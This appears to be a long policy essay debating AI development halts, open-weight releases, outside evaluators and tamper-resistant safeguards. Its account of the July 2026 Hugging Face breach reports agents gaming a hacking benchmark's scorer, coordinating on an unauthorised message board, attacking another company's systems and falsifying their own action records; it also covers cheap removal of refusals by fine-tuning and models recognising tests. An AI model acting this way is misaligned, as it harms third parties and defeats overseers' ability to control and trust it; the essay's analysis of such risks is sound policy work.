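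A more serious problem for safety is that the score mostly reflects pre-training. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. Pachocki lists this weakness himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

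Spacing the thresholds is also difficult. Some of the text is unpredictable, so no model's score can fall below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger jumps in ability. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps.

Because of these problems, OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity may still work better than a limit on computing power, since companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Amodei, who prefers capability thresholds to computing caps, welcomed the score as a step towards a common measure.

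### Who could say no

| | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's shared standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | A qualified agency | Developers, by agreement |
| Who tests | Government agencies or licensed third parties, with embedded evaluators inside each company | Not specified |
| Who can say no | Regulators, over release, training and internal use | Each developer, by keeping its commitment |
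| What follows a breach | Regulators could block the model, and the company would remain liable for careless harm | Not specified |

According to Diario TI, the main difference is that Amodei's plan leaves decisions to the law, while OpenAI's leaves them to an agreement between laboratories. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September, but its November post includes no specific role for government and nobody to check whether companies respect the limits.

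That is a large gap, given why OpenAI wants shared standards. The company complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and says that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. An agreement that nobody verifies would leave it in much the same position, because it still would not know whether its rivals were doing what they had promised.

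Amodei's plan deals with this better, at least in principle. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. But his plan depends on lawmakers, who move slowly. In September he suggested that companies set voluntary standards in the meantime and have embedded evaluators check compliance. An agreement like OpenAI's could serve this purpose if it had such evaluators.

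### Would companies be judging themselves?

Critics can fairly say that an approval system is only as strict as the people who give approval. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards itself, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has an obvious reason to approve them.

Supporters reply that the evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from outside the company. Licensed testers would answer to the government, which could withdraw a lenient tester's licence. Embedded evaluators would see how the company trained a model and whether staff followed its published procedures, which the finished model doesn't reveal. They could also report incidents that managers would prefer to keep quiet.

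Experience so far supports only part of this reply. METR, one of the groups working with Anthropic, reported that the company's capabilities had advanced almost twice as fast over the past year, mainly because it used its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to a TechCrunch account cited by Diario TI. Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says they have not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can't do much about these limits, but a legal right of access would let them insist.

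The choice of evaluator is another weak point. In its June legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic said each developer should "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator". If developers can choose among evaluators, they may prefer a lenient one. Government standards would limit this, and having a regulator assign evaluators would limit it further.

Mowshowitz also doubts that tests and audits would have any effect. Laboratories already test their models before release, and he thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate one as its real policy. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI adds that Anthropic has lobbied for minimal oversight, despite what its chief executive writes. A draft bill from Anthropic,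 which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. Amodei's November essay says those laws should mostly stay in place.

Outside evaluators can therefore address the objection that companies are judging themselves, but only if a company can't choose a lenient evaluator, withhold evidence or ignore the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily offered evaluators access, but only a law could give a regulator the power to refuse approval. Even a fully independent evaluator would need tests that work, and Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

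## The case for halting development, not only release

Supporters of a development halt argue that testing a model requires running it, so a dangerous model already exists by the time tests begin. A release pause keeps the model from customers, but thieves may still copy its weights from the developer's computers, and employees keep using it. The model can do harm during a test or help build its successor. A release pause might even speed up work on the successor, since a company that isn't serving its newest model to customers has more chips free for research.

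Miotti and Wasil made an early version of the argument in *Taking control* (2023). They objected that company safety policies treat a frontier model as safe until a test shows otherwise, and that such tests would need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody has. They wanted developers to show that a very powerful system would be safe before building it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

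The best evidence for this view comes from a test that went wrong. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, about 200 in all according to a security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat, came across one another, and started sharing what they learned on a message board OpenAI had not authorised.

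OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Once the attack began, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined it, although their written reasoning showed they recognised it was unethical and outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always as small trials.

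Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

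No rule on release would have prevented any of this. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that an internal model carried out most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 5%. OpenAI was also measuring the kind of ability a regulator would want measured before a release. A strict release pause might therefore lead to more tests like this one.

By early September Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI happened during the companies' own tests.

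It is less clear how much the July attack proves. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and admitted that they might not have noticed if it had lied, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported. They also found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

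Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when she compared it with incidents six months earlier. She thought it might be the last warning anyone gets. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But it accepts that software can do terrible damage without any will of its own, and the case for a halt requires no more than that.

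The case for halting development depends on containment continuing to fail. OpenAI planned to restrict its agents' internet access, isolate them better, monitor their reasoning more closely and respond to alarms faster. If such measures work, the attack is a reason to make laboratories safer, and development can continue. Supporters of a halt can answer that four leading developers had disclosed break-ins by mid-September, and that each new model is better at finding weaknesses in containment. But a halt on training imposed that July would have been too late to prevent the attack, because OpenAI had already trained the models involved. The halt would have had to start before OpenAI built them, or also cover tests of existing models.

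### From a six-month letter to a federal bill

The demand for a halt has become stricter since 2023. In March that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking developers to use a six-month pause to agree on shared safety rules. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. No leading developer stopped in response. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

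In October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which replaced the fixed period with conditions. Superintelligence is AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental work. Sanders's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a safety law. His bill with Casar, which followed in September, applies to the models themselves.

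| Demand | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the agreed period |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No fixed period | Broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
| 2026 bill: pause | Training or altering advanced systems, and deploying unreleased ones | No fixed period | A fully staffed federal AI department with safety rules in place |
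| 2026 bill: ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | Only a later law |

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Miotti and Wasil had proposed a worldwide cap of 10²⁴, a tenth of that, which only a single international laboratory could exceed. After the American pause ended, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before deploying one. This is close to Amodei's system of approvals, but the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence.

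*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would cover any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban "precursor" abilities too, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans or modifying its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, some of this could apply to models already in use. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their permission to operate.

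The pause has two practical weaknesses. Its length would depend on how quickly the government could create and staff a new department, so an administration that disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by issuing weak rules. And if companies could not modify or fine-tune the systems covered, they could not retrain a model to fix a weakness in its refusals unless the law made an exception for safety work. They could still improve the filters around the model.

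The sponsors' case rests partly on past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their models became too dangerous. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites these promises and accuses all three companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep them. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It was still in committee in early November, when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

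### Why open-weight models might matter less

If the most advanced models pose the main danger, a pause on publishing weights targets the wrong models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent risk is recursive self-improvement, and that only frontier developers are close to it. Open-weight models are not capable enough, and most people who download them lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires. Leading companies' internal models are well ahead, and he thinks the gap is probably widening. He proposes stopping frontier development and leaving open weights alone. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

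Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* supports part of this case. It puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier. If the leading companies learned to control their own systems, they would have about that long to warn everyone else and prepare before an equally capable open model arrived. The blog's author, who is neutral about open weights, concedes that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human goals. Without a way to do that, six months' warning would be much less useful.

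The lag offers less protection against misuse, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber abilities. By late October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert (2026) thought that the cyber risks of AI models had begun to materialise (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that attacks with open models will probably happen, and expects governments to react before the damage becomes catastrophic. Relying on that is risky, particularly with biological weapons, because the first serious attack could be very large.

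The lag also depends on the leading developers continuing to advance. If American companies stopped and foreign developers of open-weight models kept up their pace, the gap in cyber abilities could close within months. A halt that excluded open models would then no longer cover the most capable systems.

### Would a halt store up a sudden jump?

Critics of a halt argue that computing power would pile up while it lasted. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to train. When the halt ended, developers could use all of this at once and produce a far more capable model with no intermediate versions to learn from. People in the field call this a compute overhang. Its size is roughly:

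Jump = (h × e)^t

Suppose that during a halt, the computing power available for one training run and the efficiency of training both double every year. After six months, developers could train with twice as much effective computing power as before the halt. After two years, they could use 16 times as much.

Those growth rates are only an illustration, and a halt would probably lower them. Companies buy chips partly to train new models, and they find better training methods partly by training large ones. If h and e both fell to 1.3, companies could make a jump of about 2.9 times when a two-year halt ended. The rates might not fall that far, because companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers, and the Sanders and Casar bill would let researchers continue experiments below the threshold.

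Without a halt, developers would use the same growth gradually. In the first example, they would still reach the 16-fold increase after two years, probably with several models in between. Since a halt would not make AI more powerful by that date than it would otherwise have been, the objection has to be that those intermediate models would teach researchers more about safety than two years of studying existing ones. This is plausible, since some dangers appear only in more capable models, but the July attack shows that learning from new models carries risks too.

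The objection also assumes that the halt ends all at once. A government could raise the limit in stages, perhaps doubling it each time and requiring tests before the next increase. If it can enforce a halt, it should be able to enforce a gradual return. The danger would be much greater if a court struck down the halt or a new administration abandoned it. A moratorium on data centres would reduce the stockpile itself, but it would do far more harm to people who use AI for ordinary work.

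### What if rivals continue?

Amodei rejects a stop partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. President Trump makes a similar argument, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them.

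Competition among American companies is a fairly easy problem to solve, because a law would stop them all at the same time. The objection that foreign rivals would overtake the United States during a halt depends on several assumptions. Rivals must be willing to continue when the United States stops, and able to overtake it without newer American models to copy through distillation. The halt must also last long enough for them to do so. If the American lead is only a few months, a short halt might reduce it only slightly, but a two-year halt could eliminate it.

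The reply also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. If nobody can, an American victory would be no safer than a Chinese one, and both governments would have a reason to stop. Amodei believes companies can build it safely, so his position is consistent, but someone who doubts that has much less reason to keep racing.

Two governments that both wanted to stop would still need a way to check on each other, and an open-ended halt by one country alone is hard to defend if the other carries on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

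## The case against holding releases back

Opponents of a pause mostly defend open-weight releases, for which a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. They say that the added danger is smaller than it looks, and that a pause would lose the benefits of openness. They also fear that it would give more power to a few companies and more of the market to China. Someone could accept any one of these arguments without the others.

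### Measuring the added risk

A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore asked how much risk an open model adds to what people could already do with existing tools or closed models. They called this the marginal risk. Most of them worked at universities, though a few worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta. Their method has six steps:

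1. **Name the threat.** Say who the attacker is, what resources they have and what they would do.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Work out how often, and how easily, people could do this without an open model.
3. **List the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. **Estimate the added risk.** Look for evidence that the model makes the attack easier or gets it past those defences.
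5. **Estimate the cost of defending.** Consider new defences too, including ones that use AI.
6. **State the assumptions.** Say what would have to stay true for the answer to hold.

The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two threats in 2024 and got opposite answers. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because anyone could use a model that someone else had fine-tuned for the purpose, some of these models ran on a phone, and good defences were hard to find. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped steps in the method. Those six studies couldn't show on their own that open models had made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily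 wrong.

The low estimate of marginal risk for software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence changing little as models improved. Both assumptions looked much weaker by late 2026, after the summer's break-ins and the wave of disclosed software flaws. Any estimate of marginal risk becomes outdated as newer models replace the ones it covers. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their method cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

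The US government used the same concept later in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. NTIA's chapter on safety, *Public Safety*, found that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the added cyber risk unclear and warned that later models might be different.

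### What a trial with novices found

Biology is the most important case because a successful attack could spread around the world. A novice working alone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence can already consult scientific papers, textbooks and videos. The existing defences are partly legal and partly practical, since the work requires skill, equipment and materials. Researchers can measure how much a model adds.

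Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus used in research. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to testing an unfiltered model than a normal hosted one.

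Opponents of restrictions can fairly say that the best models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

But a difference of one person can't show that the models added nothing. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggested some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps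 tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate effect is therefore quite possible, though a very large one is unlikely.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems solved at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The contrast suggests that the main obstacle in Hong's laboratory was practical skill. Models working alone also often did better than novices using them, so easier tools or more practice could help novices get more from the models.

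The trial is weak evidence of how much a 2026 model would help. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA, and software can now connect models to laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". They also did not test trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's errors. In one respect the trial may overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

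### Putting the defences elsewhere

Opponents also object to making the model the main line of defence. A removal-cost test like Harris's puts a much heavier burden on open-weight developers, who can't rely on filters or account bans and whose weights an attacker can alter without having to steal them. NTIA cites researchers who stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training the whole Llama 2 family at about $6 million. Training one version would have cost less than that, but still so much more than $200 that it would have failed any sensible version of Harris's test.

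AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that licensing, export controls and liability rules have the same effect, because open developers can't control copies of their models. It says exempting cheaper models doesn't solve the problem, because open developers who pass the cutoff near the frontier suddenly face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply.

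The commentary proposes sharing the work of defence among more organisations. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials, including custom DNA. Unlike safeguards in a model, these defences work whichever model the attacker uses, including a foreign or stolen one. Harris also wanted many of these defences, but he wanted the pause to give people time to build them.

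Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the complaint about unequal burdens, arguing in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can allow every open release and also prevent catastrophic misuse. Some rules are lighter on open models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the summer of 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. It would exempt open-weight models because nobody can shut them down, and Mowshowitz thinks this rewards them for being unsafe.

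The dispute over outside defences is sharpest in biology. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Amodei fears that attackers would move much faster than defenders and thinks the attackers might need only "widely available materials". Suppose an attack took eight weeks to prepare and the defences took three years to build. A government that waited for the first attack to start building them would leave people exposed for most of those three years. In that case, waiting for proof of harm, as opponents often recommend, would be a terrible policy.

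Opponents can answer that vaccines and stockpiles take years, but a DNA supplier can refuse an order the same day. Screening orders could stop many attackers if making a dangerous virus still requires custom DNA and nearly all suppliers take part. It will stop few if Amodei is right that widely available materials would be enough. Neither his prediction nor Hong's trial settles whether custom DNA is needed, and opponents can't count on outside defences that don't yet exist.

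Opponents of holding releases back have a better case for access in cybersecurity. Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models after the July attack shows that indiscriminate refusals hurt defenders. However, a hosted model with verified access for security teams could have met the same need, and such access is easier to withdraw.

### What openness provides

Twenty-five companies and organisations initially signed the July letter defending open weights, after reports that officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included France's Mistral and Germany's SAP.

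The letter gives practical reasons for openness. A hospital or factory can run an open model on its own computers, keep its data private and adapt the model to its work. It can use expensive frontier models only for the hardest problems, and it doesn't depend on one supplier's prices. The letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions".

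Releasing model weights also helps scientists. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and that companies make experiments impossible to repeat when they retire hosted models. They add that weights alone are not enough for some research, such as tracing a model's biases to its training data, which most developers keep private.

The letter's claim that openness also makes AI safer is weaker. It relies on a comparison with open-source software, in which many people look for flaws and fix them. People can find flaws in an open model too, but nobody can make attackers install the fixes, and by the letter's own account, developers can't control weights once they are released. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wider use of open models would also increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia, one of the signatories. Anthropic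 has a commercial interest too, but these interests don't make either the letter or Anthropic's warnings wrong.

Supporters of a pause can keep most of these benefits by limiting it to dangerous models. Even Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records probably doesn't need a model that can break into a hardened operating system. Harris's original pause would have hurt ordinary users much more, because his $100,000 threshold was far below what Llama 2 cost. Opponents of a narrower pause have to argue that the most capable models will become essential. AI Frontiers expects this and says older open models would then be a poor substitute.

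### Who controls the most capable models

One argument against holding releases back is that a few companies could gain too much control over AI, even if open models are unsafe and the companies' safety concerns are sincere. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration two days before the larger letter, saying that restricting foreign models could create a monopoly among AI giants.

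The concern is partly about prices, but more about who decides what AI may do. The developer of a hosted model sets the rules for everyone who uses it, while users of an open model can change them. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that when many products depend on the same model, one flaw could affect them all. They compare this to Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws that affected huge numbers of computers because so many had Intel or ARM-based processors. AI Frontiers calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of companies.

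A pause that covered hosted models could increase the developer's private advantage, because its staff would keep using its newest model while customers and rivals could not. That advantage would grow for as long as the pause lasted. Supporters of a pause need to address this, and Amodei's proposed limits on internal use would do so in part.

But publishing weights spreads power less than its advocates suggest. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it would do much about concentration among chip makers and computing providers. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to train frontier models, and that they could stop giving them away at any time. Meta, for years the best-known American advocate of open models, delayed its largest one in 2025 and suggested that it might keep future models closed. People who use free models from large companies still depend on those companies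 to keep releasing them. Competition law and outside oversight would address that power more directly, without requiring anyone to publish a dangerous model.

### Competition with China

Opponents also warn that if American developers hold back, people will use Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models already made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It also argues that the Chinese models are less safe. In a 2025 government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, while the American comparison models complied with 8%. An American pause could therefore leave users worldwide with more dangerous models than they would otherwise have chosen.

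Hedlin also thinks the two governments would find it easier to agree on safety rules if both had leading open models to restrict, because each would be giving up something comparable. He wants Washington to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, for open models that meet set standards for performance and safety.

This argument is strongest for models no more dangerous than those China has already published. If Kimi K3 is on Hugging Face, an American model with similar abilities and better safeguards adds little risk. But publishing a model that is much better at hacking would give Chinese developers and criminals the same abilities and end America's lead in them. The United States can compete on price, reliability and security without publishing its most dangerous models.

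The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American releases instead of waiting for occasional ones. Companies that agreed to slow down together might need similar legal protection, so the bargain could appeal to both sides of the debate over a pause.

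The plan's difficulty is its schedule. The released models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without threatening the companies' trade secrets. The institute itself calls this range narrow. If no model met all three conditions when a release was due, either the company would miss the deadline or the evaluators would face pressure to lower their standards. The plan would need to let evaluators postpone a release without the company losing its antitrust protection.

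### American policy since the 2024 report

The Trump administration has largely sided with opponents of holding releases back. In September 2026 Trump refused to slow AI development, saying the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Beijing dismissed the American companies' calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

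The administration tests some models before release but exempts open ones, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August. The plan asks companies to voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, adds that the government might review an exempt model later if its abilities jumped. That review would come too late to stop anything if the model's weights had already been published.

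Official support for open-weight models has limits. A White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security omitted them, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. In November, however, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support", according to *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* in The Straits Times. The government was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Two Republican committee chairs wanted it to ban those models from federal agencies and contractors, and to give American open-weight developers more computing power.

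This goes further than the 2024 advice. Monitoring requires knowing what new models can do, and exempting open models from government tests removes one of the best ways to find out.

### Facts and the burden of proof

Research could settle part of this dispute. A larger version of Hong's trial would show how much 2026 models help novices in the laboratory. Researchers could measure how many DNA suppliers screen orders and how quickly hospitals and utilities install software patches. Economists could study whether customers who can't get an American open model switch to a Chinese one or pay for a hosted one.

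The rest of the dispute is about what to do until the evidence is clearer. AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models by default, and let governments restrict them only if there were good evidence of an unacceptable risk and no less burdensome way to reduce it. Harris would make the developer show that the model is safe. The choice matters for results like Hong's pooled estimate, which ranges from a slight reduction in success to more than a doubling. A similar result for a new model would allow publication under the first rule, because nobody has proved that the model helps attackers, but would block it under Harris's, because the developer hasn't ruled out a large effect.

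AI Frontiers says that nobody would accept restrictions on groceries or electricity without compelling evidence of harm. But shops can recall bad food and power companies can cut the supply, while nobody can take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous. If a developer holds back a harmless model for six months, the public loses only six months of use. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer when a model has plausible catastrophic abilities. The reason is weaker if the required proof is impossible, because the public would then never get to use the model.

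The two sides are closer on testing than their rhetoric suggests. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release and to explain their decision. Amodei wants mandatory tests for open and closed models alike. They would still disagree about whether a developer may publish a model when the tests are inconclusive.

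## Whether safeguards can survive changes to published weights

Much of this disagreement would fade if developers could publish a model whose safeguards stayed in place. Since 2022 researchers have been trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to keep working when someone with the weights tries to remove them. They have trained models against simulated attacks, designed models so that harmful retraining ruins them, and kept dangerous material out of the training data. Keeping the material out has worked best so far, though the strongest evidence comes from small models and covers only biology.

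### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests, but the knowledge from pre-training stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" on top of abilities that hardly change. An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model virology, for example, because a little retraining removes the refusals and the model then answers using what it learned in pre-training.

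Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards at almost no cost. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune. Training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid its refusals.

Developers can also try to erase knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, but early methods mostly hid it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested one of these methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used four-option multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, where guessing would score 25%. The original model answered 70.5% correctly and the treated one 31.2%. After a series of fine-tuning attacks, the treated model averaged 64.9%, regaining most of the accuracy it had lost.

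Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how much danger a model's refusals conceal. They multiply two measurements:

D = A × C

A is the share of weapons-related test questions the model answers correctly, and C is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to help with. D is an estimate of the model's usable dangerous ability. The safety gap is the change in D when someone removes the safeguards.

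Suppose two models each comply with 5% of dangerous requests when their safeguards are intact and 95% when the safeguards are removed. If the smaller model answers 35% of the questions correctly, its safety gap is 0.35 × 0.90, or about 0.32. If the larger one answers 75% correctly, its gap is about 0.68. With safeguards intact, D (accuracy times compliance) is only about 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger, so testing the published versions would show little difference between them.

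Those figures are only an illustration, but Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the gap widened as the models grew. Their measure is crude, since a model with no relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, and the questions cover related knowledge rather than actual weapons instructions. Still, the result explains why refusals are an especially poor safeguard for the most capable open models. An attacker gains more by removing refusals from a model that has more knowledge.

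### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make a safeguard that would survive retraining. In their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts it after each attack. They assumed that an attacker has the weights but will spend far less than the original training cost, because anyone willing to spend that much could train an unprotected model instead. Harris's removal-cost test relies on the same comparison.

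Training proceeds in five steps:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering.
2. The developer runs a short simulated attack on a copy.
3. The developer measures how much dangerous ability the attacked copy has regained.
4. The developer changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving ordinary ability.
5. The developer repeats this with other attacks, for 750 rounds in the experiments on weapons knowledge.

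Written as an objective, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ × average of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × U(θ)

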